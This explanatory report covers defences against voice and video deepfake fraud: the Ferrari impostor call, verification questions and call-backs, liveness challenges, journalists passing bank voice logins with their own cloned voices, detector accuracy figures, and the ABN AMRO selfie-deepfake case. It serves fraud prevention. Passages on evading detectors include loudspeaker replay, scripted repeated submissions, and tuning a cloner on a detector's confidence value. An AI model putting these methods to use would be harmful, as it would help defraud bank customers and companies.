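In July 2024 an executive at the Italian carmaker Ferrari also doubted that a request came from the top of his company, and he settled the matter by asking the caller a question. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) bases its account on WhatsApp messages that Bloomberg saw and on unnamed people familiar with the episode. Ferrari declined to comment.

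The messages seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, though not from his usual number. They mentioned a big acquisition, told the executive who received them to expect a non-disclosure agreement from a lawyer, and asked for "utmost discretion". Then a man with Vigna's southern Italian accent phoned and said he was using a different phone because the matter was confidential. He said the deal might run into trouble over China and needed a currency hedge. The executive was already suspicious and thought he heard something slightly mechanical in the voice. He apologised and said he had to identify the caller. When he asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

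The caller's story was much like the one that later worked at Fideuram, with a confidential deal, a lawyer and an excuse for the unusual approach. Unlike the false colleagues at Arup, the caller could also respond live to what the executive said. But the executive tested him with a personal question instead of relying on his voice. A correct answer would have been decent evidence that Vigna was on the line at that moment, because the executive had only just thought of the question. It would not have shown whether the hedge was sensible or whether someone had deceived Vigna.

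### Questions, code words and one-time codes

The book title worked well because it was recent, hard to guess and probably known to few people. Many personal questions are weaker. An executive's home town, university and children's names often appear in interviews or on social media. An impostor also has a fair chance of guessing the answer to a question with only a few likely answers, such as where two colleagues last had lunch.

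Private facts can also leak. If Vigna had recommended the book by email or chat, anyone with access to either account could have searched for it. The North Korean hackers in the FBI's alert, for example, take over chat accounts that may contain years of conversations. It is safer to ask about something the two people discussed only in person.

The real chief executive may also forget which book he recommended, but if an employee accepts that excuse, an impostor can use it too. The question protects the company only if a wrong or evasive answer stops the request until someone has checked it another way.

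Xataka On's *This Is a Ferrari Executive's Method to Avoid Deepfake Scams* compares the question to a family password, but the two men had not agreed on anything beforehand. A code word that people agree on in person is harder to guess than most personal facts. But everyone on the call hears it, so a fraudster who records one genuine call can use it on the next. Ferrari's question has the same problem now that newspapers have printed the answer. People therefore need a new word after each use, and they have to remember it through months without using it.

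A fraudster can also get the secret from the person who knows it. The caller could have kept the Ferrari executive waiting while an accomplice, using a clone of the executive's voice, rang the real Vigna and asked for the name of that book again. Vigna would have had little reason to refuse. This relay works even against a question the executive has just invented, as long as the fraudsters can reach Vigna quickly.

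One-time codes solve the problem of reuse. A company sends a number to the person's phone, or an app generates one, and it expires after a short time. A correct code shows that someone recently had access to the phone or app, but not who is speaking. A fraudster can pose as the bank's security department, trigger a genuine code and persuade the customer to read it out. Hardware keys avoid this because the customer has no code to read out.

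Phones could also exchange the proof themselves. *CallShield* (2026) describes a system where people share secret keys with trusted contacts in advance, offline. During a call, software hides authentication data in the audio as a watermark and corrects errors from a noisy line. The system needs no changes to the telephone network. Since users never say the key aloud, a fraudster can't simply talk them into revealing it, although someone who has stolen an unlocked phone might still pass the check.

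### Calling back

The Ferrari executive could have checked the request without any shared secret, by ringing Vigna himself. A careful call-back has five steps.

1. The employee ends the call or leaves the chat without agreeing to anything.
2. He finds the requester's number in a record that existed before the request, such as the staff directory or a signed supplier contract.
3. He dials that number himself, as a new call.
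4. He asks the person who answers to state the amount and the receiving account, and compares both with the instruction. Merely asking "Did you request a transfer?" could get a truthful yes about a different payment.
5. He releases the payment only if the details match. If nobody answers, the payment waits.

With a call-back, the employee relies on where the call went and doesn't have to judge whether a voice is real. A fraudster with a perfect clone of Vigna's voice still can't answer a phone that Vigna is carrying. Falsifying the number that appears on an incoming call, as the impostors of the Italian defence minister's staff apparently did, doesn't help him either, because anyone who dials that number still reaches its real owner.

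The main weakness of a call-back is that the employee may ring a number the fraudster supplied. At Ferrari, the caller explained his unfamiliar number before anyone had challenged it, and an obliging employee might have rung him back on it. A fraudster can also plant a number in the company's records. He might email a supplier's "new contact details" one month and its "new bank account" the next, so that the accounts department rings him to confirm the change. Companies can prevent this by confirming new contact details through the old ones.

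Fraudsters can hijack a genuine number as well. In a SIM swap, they persuade a mobile operator to move the victim's number to a SIM card they control. They may also set up call forwarding. Voice cloning makes these attacks more dangerous because a stranger who answers Vigna's phone can now sound like him. For the largest payments, it makes sense to confirm by a second route that doesn't depend on the same phone, such as an office landline or a visit.

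An employee under pressure to be quick and discreet may still skip the call-back. A company can counter this by telling its executives in advance that staff will call back, and that no executive can waive the rule over the phone.

Call-backs are harder for organisations that deal with many strangers. In *PITCH*, Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) accept that calling back and asking personal questions can often stop someone from impersonating a relative. But they point out that the contact centres of banks, insurers and government agencies handle millions of calls a day, and some have no stored information they could use to recognise a caller. They propose asking the caller to do something that voice-cloning software does badly.

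### Whispering, singing and other voice tests

*DF-Captcha* (2022) proposed live challenges for both audio and video. A person can easily press on their nose or turn around, but deepfake software trained mainly on ordinary speech and faces may omit the action or produce obvious faults. According to the paper, this puts the defender a step ahead.

To test the idea on voices, Mittal and colleagues had 100 people read sentences normally and under 20 different challenges, which produced 18,600 recordings. They used FreeVC, an open-source voice converter, to turn each recording into the voices of the other participants. This gave them 1.6 million fakes. Their software scored the damage to each clip as

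M = ⅓ [(1 − C) + W + (1 − R/5)]

where C is 1 if the clip contains the requested action and 0 if it doesn't, W is the share of word information lost, and R is a predicted sound quality on a five-point scale. Whispering, for example, gave an average score of 53% for fakes and 22% for genuine recordings. For ordinary speech, the averages were 11% and 5%.

The first column of figures below shows how well this score separated fakes from genuine clips, measured by the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fake has a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine clip, so guessing would give 50%. The other columns show how often people answered correctly on a smaller, harder set of clips.

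| What the caller did | Software, AUC | Listeners alone | Listeners who saw the software's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoke normally | 56% | 52.2% | 66.7% |
| Spoke over instrumental music | 98% | 89.2% | 94.6% |
| Cupped a hand over the mouth | 97% | 84.9% | 91.2% |
| Said foreign words | 97% | 58.5% | 71.3% |
| Whispered | 92% | 69.6% | 78.1% |
| Spoke in a high pitch | 86% | 84.5% | 90.5% |
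| Spoke softly | 71% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Sang | 70% | – | – |

The researchers kept the ten best challenges, which had an average AUC of 88.7%, and dropped ten others, including singing. Singing is likely to become an even weaker test. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) lists a 2025 research contest for software that converts singing voices. A 2024 contest on detecting fake singing drew 77 teams to its track of clean studio recordings, but none to its track of recordings from the internet.

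Across the ten challenges and ordinary speech, listeners answered correctly 72.6% of the time alone and 79.4% after seeing the software's answer. Using the software's answer whenever it had the higher confidence score raised accuracy to 84.5%. The software alone scored 87.7%, so including people's answers lowered accuracy on these clips. Mittal and colleagues still want a person to control the decision, because a company can't retrieve a genuine call after cutting it off.

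A caller needs only about six seconds for one challenge, but some of the best challenges are awkward to perform. Speaking over music requires a second device, so the researchers tested it only with people at desktop computers. Their scoring does not check whether the voice belongs to the right person, because they assumed that the company has no sample for comparison. An impostor could turn off the voice converter, whisper in his own voice and turn the converter back on. A contact-centre worker who has never heard the customer whisper might not notice.

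Some evidence suggests that these tests lose value quickly. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) proposed nine audio challenges, and FreeVC made six of them ineffective. Mittal and colleagues did not test commercial cloning services such as ElevenLabs. They argue that some challenge will always defeat a voice generator, because generators do not simulate the physics of human speech. Even if that is true, a company would need to know which challenge works against the software a particular fraudster is using.

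Delay is becoming a weaker clue as well. *Zero-VC* (2026) describes a voice converter that processes each moment of speech without using the audio that follows. On a server processor, it takes about 0.06 seconds to convert each second of speech. The published results cover ordinary conversion and do not show whether the converter can handle whispering or a hand over the mouth.

### Turning the head and covering the face

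In *GOTCHA*, Mittal, Hegde and Memon (2022) ran similar tests on video. They filmed 47 people performing eight tasks and used three systems to swap or animate their faces. Viewers separated fakes from genuine videos with an AUC of 88.6%, and an automatic score reached 80.1%. The automatic score compared each fake with a genuine video of the same person doing the same task, an advantage a company would lack on a real call.

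Four years later, Firc and colleagues tested similar actions against newer tools. The two studies used different measures, so the table is mainly useful for comparing actions within each column. A higher figure means the action exposed fakes better.

| Action | *GOTCHA*, average damage to the fake | Firc and colleagues, AUC against DeepFaceLive | Firc and colleagues, AUC against FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
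| None | 13.0% | 84.7% | 91.0% |
| Moving the head | 26.5% | 92.7% | 94.3% |
| Changing expression | 61.3% | 87.1% | 92.4% |
| Covering part of the face with a hand | 91.4% | 88.2% | 84.0% |

Covering the face was the best challenge in the older study. Against FaceFusion, it made fakes harder to detect than when the person sat still. FaceFusion can recognise a hand in front of the face and leave it out of the swap, which probably explains the result, but Firc and colleagues did not repeat the test with that feature turned off. The exact figures are also uncertain because there were only six participants.

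Fraudsters can buy software that handles the same test. Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI* reports that the Hong Kong police advised people to ask a video caller to wave a hand in front of the face, and that the sellers of Haotian AI, a face-swapping program, then advertised that it could pass. 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* (2026) describes a live test of the program on Microsoft Teams. A man using the reporter's face pinched his cheek, covered his nose and stroked his chin, and the face swap did not visibly fail. This was one demonstration, judged by eye, but it included several actions that researchers had proposed as challenges.

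IBTimes UK's *What Is The Three-Finger Test?* reports that another fraudster lost his disguise when the other person on the call asked him to hold three fingers in front of his face. A visible fault like this is a strong reason to end the call, but passing the challenge is much weaker evidence that the caller is real, because a fraudster may have better software. Refusing the challenge or blaming a bad connection must also count as a failure.

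Several random challenges work better than one. Mittal and colleagues spent about three weeks training an improved face swap that withstood many challenges given one at a time, especially those that involved covering the face. After four challenges in a row, both human viewers and software gave it damage scores close to 90%. The swap needed plenty of varied footage of the target, which limits it mainly to celebrities, though a chief executive who often appears on video may be almost as easy to copy.

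Firc and colleagues also found that detection improved when they combined several actions. The AUC was 87.8% while the person sat still and 98.8% when they averaged the results over all the actions in a session. Their complete system missed 2.8% of fakes and turned away 11.1% of genuine users. Fakes also took about a second longer to complete each action, but faster hardware could shorten that delay.

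Challenges of this kind are designed to detect faces drawn by software. Chen and Xu (2026) point out in *RoboFake* that a robot with a realistic face would pass them, because no software has to redraw the face when a hand moves in front of it. Such a robot would also defeat SFake, which makes the caller's phone vibrate and checks whether the face blurs to match. Today's robot faces do not look human enough for this, so face-swapping software is the more immediate problem.

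Once a model can imitate a whisper or keep a swapped face intact behind a hand, any fraudster with access to it can pass those live challenges on every call. But the fraudster still won't know which book Vigna recommended or receive calls made to Vigna's number. AI can help with these indirectly, for example by searching stolen emails for likely answers or cloning a customer's voice to deceive a mobile operator. However, the fraudster has to obtain something new for each target, and the company can make that harder by changing its secrets and protecting its contact records.

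### Detection software during calls

Companies also sell software that looks for signs of fakery throughout a call. McConvey (2026), in *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations*, reports that Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop are adding this continuous detection to live conversations. With it, employees don't have to ask a senior executive to complete a live challenge, such as pinching his cheek, and they might get a warning before they send money.

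Detecting a fake during a call is harder than examining a recording afterwards. *Defense Against Synthetic Speech* (2026) explains that voice conversion is designed to preserve natural rhythm and tone, and that compression and background noise can hide the remaining faults. *SENTRY* (2026) criticises existing tools for analysing only the sound, usually after the conversation has ended, and proposes using network signals as well, such as irregular arrival times of audio packets.

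The available independent evidence is mainly about research models, and little of it shows how well the commercial products work. In the video study by Mittal and colleagues, two well-known detectors reached AUCs of only 50.0% and 53.7%, hardly better than guessing. The detector that Firc and colleagues used did much better on stationary faces, although its developers had not trained it on either face-swapping tool. A buyer cannot assume that a detector that works well against one generator will work well against another.

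Chen and Xu's tests show how much the choice of detector and the picture quality can matter. They set six public detectors to flag 5% of genuine faces in a standard collection, then ran them on video of a physical robot. Three flagged at least 97% of the robot frames, one flagged 47%, and two flagged less than 7%. Moderate image compression cut one detector's rate from 47% to 9%, and stronger compression cut another's from nearly 100% to 33%. A robot is an unusual test for software designed to find edited video, but ordinary video calls also compress the picture. The detectors also wrongly flagged between 7% and 15% of genuine human faces that the researchers had cropped, resized and re-encoded in the same way as the robot footage.

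Even a perfect detector of synthetic media would miss the North Korean hackers' recordings, because the faces in them are real. If AI agents start making authorised calls with synthetic voices, a bank that rejects every artificial voice will also turn away legitimate calls more often. If it accepts these calls, it still has to find out whose instructions the agents are following.

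## Voice logins at banks, and how well software detects cloned speech

Some banks use telephone systems that compare a caller's voice with a stored sample of the customer's voice and give access to the account if the two are similar enough. Two journalists have got into their own accounts by playing these systems clones of their voices.

In 2023, Joseph Cox used a clone of his own voice to get past the voice login at Lloyds, a British bank, as he described in Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*. He recorded about five minutes of himself reading European data protection law and uploaded it to ElevenLabs, which made the clone for free. When he called the bank, he typed in his date of birth and played a sound file of the clone saying "my voice is my password". The system rejected several attempts. Cox then had ElevenLabs read a longer text, which gave the speech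 a more natural rhythm, and the system let him in, giving him access to his balance and recent transactions.

In 2024, the BBC reporter Shari Vahl also used a clone of her own voice to pass the voice checks at Santander and Halifax. Vahl writes in *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks* that an expert made the clone from a radio interview, which a stranger could also have used. The clone worked through studio speakers at the office and later through an ordinary iPad speaker at her kitchen table. When Santander introduced its voice login, FF News reported that it could detect a recording played over the telephone.

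Each reporter needed something besides the voice. Cox needed his date of birth, which is usually easy to find. Vahl called from her registered phone number, and she thinks a criminal would have to steal the phone and keep it unlocked. Fraudsters can also fake the number that appears on a call, though her test does not show whether Santander would have noticed a faked number.

Neither reporter describes moving any money, and Santander says it makes further checks depending on what the caller wants. But a list of recent transactions is already useful to a criminal. Vahl mentions a woman who believed a criminal worked for her bank because he knew what she had bought.

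Lloyds and Santander said they had seen no fraud of this kind and that voice recognition was safer than security questions. Lloyds added that voice recognition had clearly reduced fraud in telephone banking. Cox thought most customers were probably better off using it, because criminals so rarely used synthetic voices. His view was reasonable in 2023, but it depends on clones staying rare, and anyone can now download a model that clones voices on a phone. A bank may also fail to notice such a fraud, because a successful clone leaves the same record as an ordinary login.

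The customer also says the same phrase at every login, so an attacker can replay it, as with a reused code word. The phrase is not tied to any particular payment.

### Who still accepts a voiceprint

Several banks in Britain and Ireland have kept the technology. AIB's *What is Voice ID?*, still online in August 2026, says the Irish bank is phasing in voice checks on several telephone lines. Identity Week's *NatWest to change biometric data rules for online banking users* reports that NatWest uses biometric data such as voices and faces to verify customers. The technology has not changed, but since 20 May 2026 the bank has relied on its own "legitimate interests" to process this data instead of asking for consent.

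Voice recognition can also help a customer send money. According to a decision by the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, a NatWest customer rang in March 2025 to transfer a little over £20,000 to a savings account he had not paid before. The bank required a one-time passcode for a new payee, and he had no mobile phone. NatWest allowed a later transfer after he set up voice recognition.

Banks seldom discuss their security, so it is hard to say how many use voice logins. In a complaint about Halifax, the Financial Ombudsman Service found it reasonable for the bank to keep such details from customers, and left the choice of voice recognition to the bank's commercial judgement. In the United States, Chase, Wells Fargo and TD Bank all advertised voice checks in 2023. In 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference he was terrified that some institutions still accepted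 a voiceprint, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has ‘Defeated’ Bank Voice ID Protections*.

At least one large supplier, Amazon, has left the market. It stopped supporting its voice recognition service for call centres on 20 May 2026, five years after launching it, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025). One consultant quoted in the article blames Amazon's lack of expertise and investment, so cloning may not be the reason.

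NIST forbids voice comparison in its guidelines for US federal agencies, which private banks don't have to follow. The guidelines allow face, fingerprint and iris comparison if the system mistakes one person for another at most once in 10,000 comparisons. In testing, the system should also accept fewer than 7% of presentation attacks. Software that detects these attacks is required for faces and recommended for fingerprints and irises. Agencies may not use voice comparison even with a good detector.

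A phone call would also break NIST's rule that a central system must first authenticate the sensor, because the bank can't tell what microphone the caller is using, or whether the caller is using one at all.

### How speaker verification works

Speaker verification takes four steps.

1. At enrolment, the customer speaks to the system. A neural network turns the recording into a speaker embedding, and the bank stores this list of numbers as the voiceprint.
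2. When somebody rings and claims to be the customer, the network turns the new speech into a second list.
3. The software calculates how similar the two lists are. A common measure is cosine similarity, s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), where a is the stored list and b the new one. It is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.
4. The system accepts the caller if s reaches a threshold that the bank or its supplier has chosen.

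The threshold has to allow for some variation, because nobody sounds exactly the same twice. A lower threshold accepts more customers who have a cold or a bad line, but also more strangers. Developers usually choose it by running the software on recordings of many people and measuring the share of strangers it accepts, called the false-acceptance rate.

The strangers in such a test speak in their own voices, so a false-acceptance rate of 0.01% means that one in 10,000 of them happens to sound enough like the customer to get in. The rate doesn't predict how often the system will accept a clone, which is made to sound like the customer. A system with that rate could accept 1% of clones or 90%, and the only way to find out is to test it with clones.

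Banks have often defended voiceprints by comparing them to fingerprints. AIB tells customers that a voiceprint is just as unique and covers more than 100 characteristics, including the length of the vocal tract. Even if no two people share a voiceprint, that protects a customer only from people using their natural voices, not from a clone of the customer's own voice.

### Clones against a voiceprint

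Hong and colleagues tested three open-source voice-cloning systems on 50 Mandarin speakers, half of them women. They gave each system 20 minutes of speech per person and had it generate another 20 minutes in that person's voice. They then ran the cloned speech through a speaker verification model with a false-acceptance rate of 0.01%.

| Cloning system | Average similarity to the real speaker | Share of clones accepted |
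|---|---|---|
| RVC | 0.558 | 43.1% |
| GPT-SoVITS | 0.598 | 56.2% |
| Bert-VITS2 | 0.679 | 82.7% |

Even the weakest system's clones got in thousands of times more often than an ordinary stranger. The threshold was probably between the average scores of RVC's and GPT-SoVITS's clones, at about 0.58, since RVC's got in slightly less than half the time and GPT-SoVITS's slightly more. Raising it to 0.7 would stop many clones but also turn away many real customers, because two genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8.

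A fraudster may also get several attempts, as Cox did. If each attempt had an independent 43.1% chance of success, at least one of three would work about 82% of the time. Some voices are probably harder to clone than others, so repeated attempts on the same customer would help less than that, although the fraudster can change the settings each time.

Hong and colleagues' figures come from a research model they trained on more than 2,000 hours of public recordings, although they describe the systems they defeated as commercial. A bank's software may do better or worse. Their clones also had four times as much speech to learn from as Cox's. Still, cloned voices got through in all three of the bank tests by Cox and Vahl, which used real commercial systems.

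### Detecting synthetic speech

A bank can add a second program, a detector that judges whether speech is synthetic, regardless of whose voice it is. Detectors also give each clip a score, and someone has to choose a threshold. The missed-fake rate is the share of fakes the detector accepts as real, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine clips it flags as fake. Changing the threshold to lower one rate raises the other.

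Researchers often summarise a detector's accuracy with the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine clips flagged. At that threshold, a detector with an EER of 1% misses 1% of fakes and flags 1% of genuine clips. Guessing gives an EER of 50%. The EER is convenient for ranking detectors, but a bank would rarely choose that threshold, because it has far more genuine callers than fake ones.

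Hong and colleagues trained several detectors on their clones. The best one combined XLS-R, a model pretrained on 436,000 hours of speech in many languages, with AASIST, a network designed to detect fake speech. It reached an equal error rate of 0.83% on speakers who weren't in its training data. But the fakes in that test came from the same three cloning systems as those used in training.

The researchers then tried clips from eight other text-to-speech systems, and the EER rose to 24.84%. This second test used only 157 real clips and 169 fakes, so the true figure could easily be seven points higher or lower. Even 18% would be more than twenty times the original EER.

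Other changes hurt the detector's accuracy much less. Although it had trained on Mandarin fakes, its EER on two sets of English recordings was 3.48% and 4.59%. Loud background noise raised the EER to 16.24%, but training on noisy speech brought that down to 2.55%. A bank can prepare a detector for noise because it knows what its phone lines sound like, but it doesn't know which speech generator a fraudster will use next.

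In *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, Singh, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 12,000 clips from three recent speech generators. They also found that detectors that worked well on one generator could fail on another. The researchers work for UncovAI and report that the company's own detector separated real from fake speech almost perfectly.

Suppose a fraudster uses a new generator whose clones pass speaker verification as often as Bert-VITS2's did, and pass the detector 24.84% of the time. If the two checks fail independently, about 21% of the clones would pass both, compared with 82.7% for speaker verification alone. But at the same setting, the detector would also flag about a quarter of the bank's genuine customers.

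### Three test sets

Detectors can look excellent or useless depending on the recordings that researchers choose, and three public collections show how much these can differ.

ASVspoof 5 is the latest edition of a long-running research contest. Its main test set has 680,774 clips, about four in five of them fake. The genuine speech comes from audiobook recordings, and the fakes come from 16 kinds of attack that the contestants' detectors had not been trained on. The organisers passed the clips through several kinds of compression, including those used in mobile calls, and through real phone and Bluetooth equipment.

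For *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected 24,529 short clips, real and fake, of 180 public figures in 14 languages from seven social media platforms. They counted a clip as fake if the video included a disclosure that AI was used, or if the person said something clearly at odds with their known views, and they left out doubtful cases. The set therefore lacks the most plausible fakes, which nobody has identified, and some of its labels may be wrong.

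The EchoFake dataset covers the kind of replay Vahl did with her iPad. Its 31,591 clips include real speech and the output of 11 recent voice-cloning systems. Half of the clips are re-recordings of real and fake speech, played through loudspeakers and captured with phones, laptops and earbuds.

A detector that does well on one test set can fail on another. Li and colleagues took the same combination of XLS-R and AASIST as Hong and colleagues and trained it on the 2019 edition of ASVspoof. Its EER was 0.15% on that edition's test set, 7.25% on an older collection of English clips from YouTube, and 49.40% on ML-ITW, which is no better than guessing. All eleven detectors they tried had EERs between 40% and just over 50% on ML-ITW. Retraining the combination on seven other collections helped, but the best result was still 27.65%.

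### A commercial detector on all three

Newer commercial detectors do much better. In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's product on ten public test sets with more than 5.6 million clips, using one version throughout without adjusting it for any set.

| Test set | EER of ARCAS 290M | Missed fakes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
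| ASVspoof 5 | 0.14% | 0.06% | 0.16% |
| ML-ITW | 11.05% | 21.16% | 4.26% |
| EchoFake, original clips | 0.15% | 0.16% | 0.06% |
| EchoFake, after loudspeaker replay | 16.29% | 42.38% | 0.63% |

The last two columns give the errors at the product's normal threshold. On ML-ITW, ARCAS missed about one fake in five. It caught 97.0% of the Spanish fakes, but only 56.5% of the Portuguese ones and 22.7% of the 44 Russian ones. Lowering the threshold would not have caught many of the missed fakes, because the detector had scored most of them below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means certainly fake.

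Playing the fakes through a loudspeaker and re-recording them had a similarly large effect, cutting the share that ARCAS caught from 99.84% to 57.62%. Selvarajan and colleagues think that ARCAS relies on faint traces of synthesis spread across the whole recording, and that the loudspeaker and microphone obscure them. Detection also varied with the equipment, and ARCAS caught only 38.1% of the fakes re-recorded with wired earbuds.

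The detector also let through 99.37% of the genuine speech played from a loudspeaker. EchoFake counts this as correct, because a person did say the words. For a bank it would be a serious failure, because a thief could play a recording of the customer saying "my voice is my password", and the detector would find no synthetic speech in it. Banks need a separate check for replayed recordings, or a phrase that changes with every call.

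Short edits are harder still to detect. On one set of recordings in which software had replaced part of what a person said, ARCAS caught 95.08% of the fakes when at least half of the clip was synthetic, but only 4.00% when less than a tenth was. On another set, where a single word had been altered, it caught about a third. A fraudster with a recording of a manager approving a payment may need to change only the amount.

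Detectors can also wrongly flag genuine callers more often in some languages than in others. In a collection covering eight languages, ARCAS wrongly flagged 22.3% of the real Polish speech and no more than 4.4% of the real speech in any other language.

### How far to trust the figures

These are the developer's own results, but others have reported similar ones on ASVspoof 5. Selvarajan and colleagues cite the Speech DF Arena, a leaderboard on which four competing products have EERs between 0.38% and 0.79%. The academics who run it do not say whether they use the whole test set, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, an EER below 1% on ASVspoof 5 is no longer unusual, whereas the best entry in the contest itself, two years earlier, had an EER of 2.59%.

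A second leaderboard, run by Podonos, keeps its labels private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers. ARCAS ranked first of 28 systems with 99.93% accuracy, and 13 systems scored above 95%. Podonos uses recent cloned speech, but fakes circulated online seem harder to detect. In an evaluation of fakes collected in 2024, the best of eight commercial detectors was right 89% of the time, close to the 91.36% that ARCAS scored on ML-ITW.

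No independent results for commercial detectors are available on ML-ITW or EchoFake, according to Selvarajan and colleagues. But companies have little reason to exaggerate their products' failures, so the poor results they report are probably more reliable than the good ones.

Whether a bank should expect the good results or the poor ones depends partly on how the fraudster makes the call. Goldstein and Sattar (2026) warn in *The voice fraud threat to banking* that many detectors lose accuracy on ordinary phone calls because of noise and compression. Compression alone did little harm to ARCAS, whose EER on ASVspoof 5 stayed at or below 0.35% in all 12 conditions, including a simulated 2G call. A clone fed directly into a call may therefore be fairly easy to catch. But the fraudster can also hold the phone up to a loudspeaker, as Vahl did, which takes no technical skill.

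### Attackers who adapt

None of these tests includes an attacker who is trying to beat the specific detector. The makers of a public test set produce the fakes once and don't change them after seeing which ones a product catches. ASVspoof 5 does include fakes altered by two adversarial filters, one designed to mislead detectors and the other to mislead speaker verification, and ARCAS caught at least 99.9% of those clips. But the filters predate ARCAS, so they weren't designed to fool it. Selvarajan and colleagues say they did not test adaptive attacks.

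Such attacks are difficult to measure. Testers would need to make new fakes for every product, and again after each update. Their results would be hard to compare because they would depend on how much time and access the testers had. A company that finds a reliable way past its own detector is also unlikely to publish it.

A fraudster can adapt quite easily. Cox did it by changing his settings until Lloyds let him in. Somebody with access to a detector could do the same without alerting the bank. ARCAS, for example, takes an uploaded file and returns a verdict with a confidence value, so a dishonest customer could generate many versions of a sentence, submit them all and keep one that passed.

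At the missed-fake rate from ML-ITW, an attacker making ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 91% of the time. At the rate from ASVspoof 5, a success would take about 1,700 attempts on average, which would be tedious by hand but easy to script. An attacker who chose the right speech generator would need fewer attempts. Nearly half of the fakes that ARCAS missed on ASVspoof 5 came from one generator, and about one in 236 of that generator's clips got through.

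A more capable attacker could use the confidence value to train the cloning model, as the developers of ZONOS3-Mini tuned theirs with voice-similarity scores. Detection companies can make this harder by limiting how many files a customer may submit and returning a verdict without the confidence value. Goldstein and Sattar report that criminals sometimes use generative AI to test or get around voice detection, but give no figures.

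Goldstein and Sattar also mention watermarks, hidden markers that a speech generator adds to its output. A bank that finds one knows the speech is synthetic. They suggest that a missing watermark could also be a warning sign, but this seems doubtful, because human speech has no watermark. Fraudsters can also use an open model and leave the watermark out.

### One million calls

Even a detector with very low error rates can produce mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. Suppose a bank receives one million calls, and 100 of them use a cloned voice. If p is the share of calls that are cloned, m the missed-fake rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

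share of alarms that are right = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

With ARCAS's error rates on two of the test sets, the bank would get these results.

| Error rates from | Clones caught | Clones missed | Genuine calls flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | almost all 100 | fewer than 1 | about 1,600 | about 1 in 17 |
| ML-ITW | 79 | 21 | about 42,600 | about 1 in 540 |

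The detector in the first row is very good, yet 16 of every 17 people it flags are genuine customers. At five minutes per alarm, staff would need about 140 hours to check them all, which may be worth it to stop 100 frauds. Checking the alarms in the second row would take more than 3,500 hours, and staff who had seen hundreds of false alarms in a row would probably stop taking the alarms seriously.

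Fraudsters could also replay their clones through a loudspeaker. If they did so while genuine customers spoke directly into the phone, and ARCAS performed as it did on EchoFake, 42 of the 100 clones would get through. ARCAS would flag only about 600 genuine calls, however, and about 1 alarm in 11 would be right, which is better than in either row of the table.

False alarms also make it hard to know how common cloned calls are. Goldstein and Sattar, who work for a company that sells fraud detection, cite data from 2024 in which about one in 750 banking calls was flagged as potentially fraudulent. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.16% would flag one call in 625 even if every caller were genuine. The flags may be based on signs of fraud besides the voice, but the count alone can't be used to estimate how many callers used a clone. The assumed 100 in a million could be far too high or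 too low for a particular bank.

The same detector is more useful if the bank runs it only on the calls where fraud is most likely. Suppose that callers ask for a large payment to a new account in 10,000 of the million calls, and that 50 of the 100 clones are among them. At the ASVspoof 5 rates, about three in four alarms on these calls would be for cloned voices. At the ML-ITW rates, only about 1 in 12 would be, but there would be about 460 alarms in total, which a fraud team could manage to examine. The other 50 clones would go unchecked, but the bank could limit what callers may see or do on all the calls it doesn't check.

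When eleven out of twelve alarms are false, it is better to hold the payment and confirm it another way than to refuse the customer. The bank could call the customer's registered number, but about 85% of consumers no longer answer calls from unknown numbers, according to surveys that Goldstein and Sattar cite. The bank may do better to ask the customer to confirm in its app or call the number printed on their card.

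## ABN AMRO, 2025: false faces in selfie checks, and tests of liveness detection

A bank that asks customers to confirm payments in its app relies on having given the right person access to the app. Many banks check identity remotely by comparing a selfie with a photograph of an identity document. In 2025 a man from Amsterdam used altered pictures of faces to pass this check at ABN AMRO, one of the largest Dutch banks, and opened 47 accounts in other people's names.

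The Amsterdam district court sentenced him on 17 June 2026 to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, according to a summary by the broadcaster NOS in Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026). He must also pay the bank more than €13,000 (Drimble, *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes*, 2026), about twice what prosecutors had requested in March. DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026), which covered the March hearing, puts the number of accounts at 46. The later reports do not explain the difference.

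He needed other people's identity documents before he could use their faces. Some came from social media, and others from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam. The advertiser asked them for a copy of their passport or identity card, as many landlords do.

The accounts were used for bank-helpdesk fraud, among other things, according to the newspaper De Stentor, summarised in Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026). In this fraud, a caller poses as bank staff and talks a customer into moving money. The real customer approves the payment, so a check on the approver finds nothing wrong, and the money goes to an account whose supposed owner knows nothing about it. iProov (2026), a company that sells face verification, adds that border police searching the man's car found envelopes containing debit cards and PINs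 for several of the accounts, and that security cameras had filmed him depositing large sums of cash.

The scheme was discovered when one application combined a woman's identity document with a selfie that showed a man's face. *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, an article by Brightside, a company that trains staff to resist fraud, says that a human reviewer noticed the mismatch after the automated system had missed it. The reviewer only had to notice a man's face next to a woman's name, not recognise a synthetic picture, and would not have had this clue if the document had been a man's.

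In court, the man denied knowing about any deepfakes. He said he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that someone else had remotely taken over his computer and produced the images. But several of the pictures were on his phone, and he had sent money to some of the accounts.

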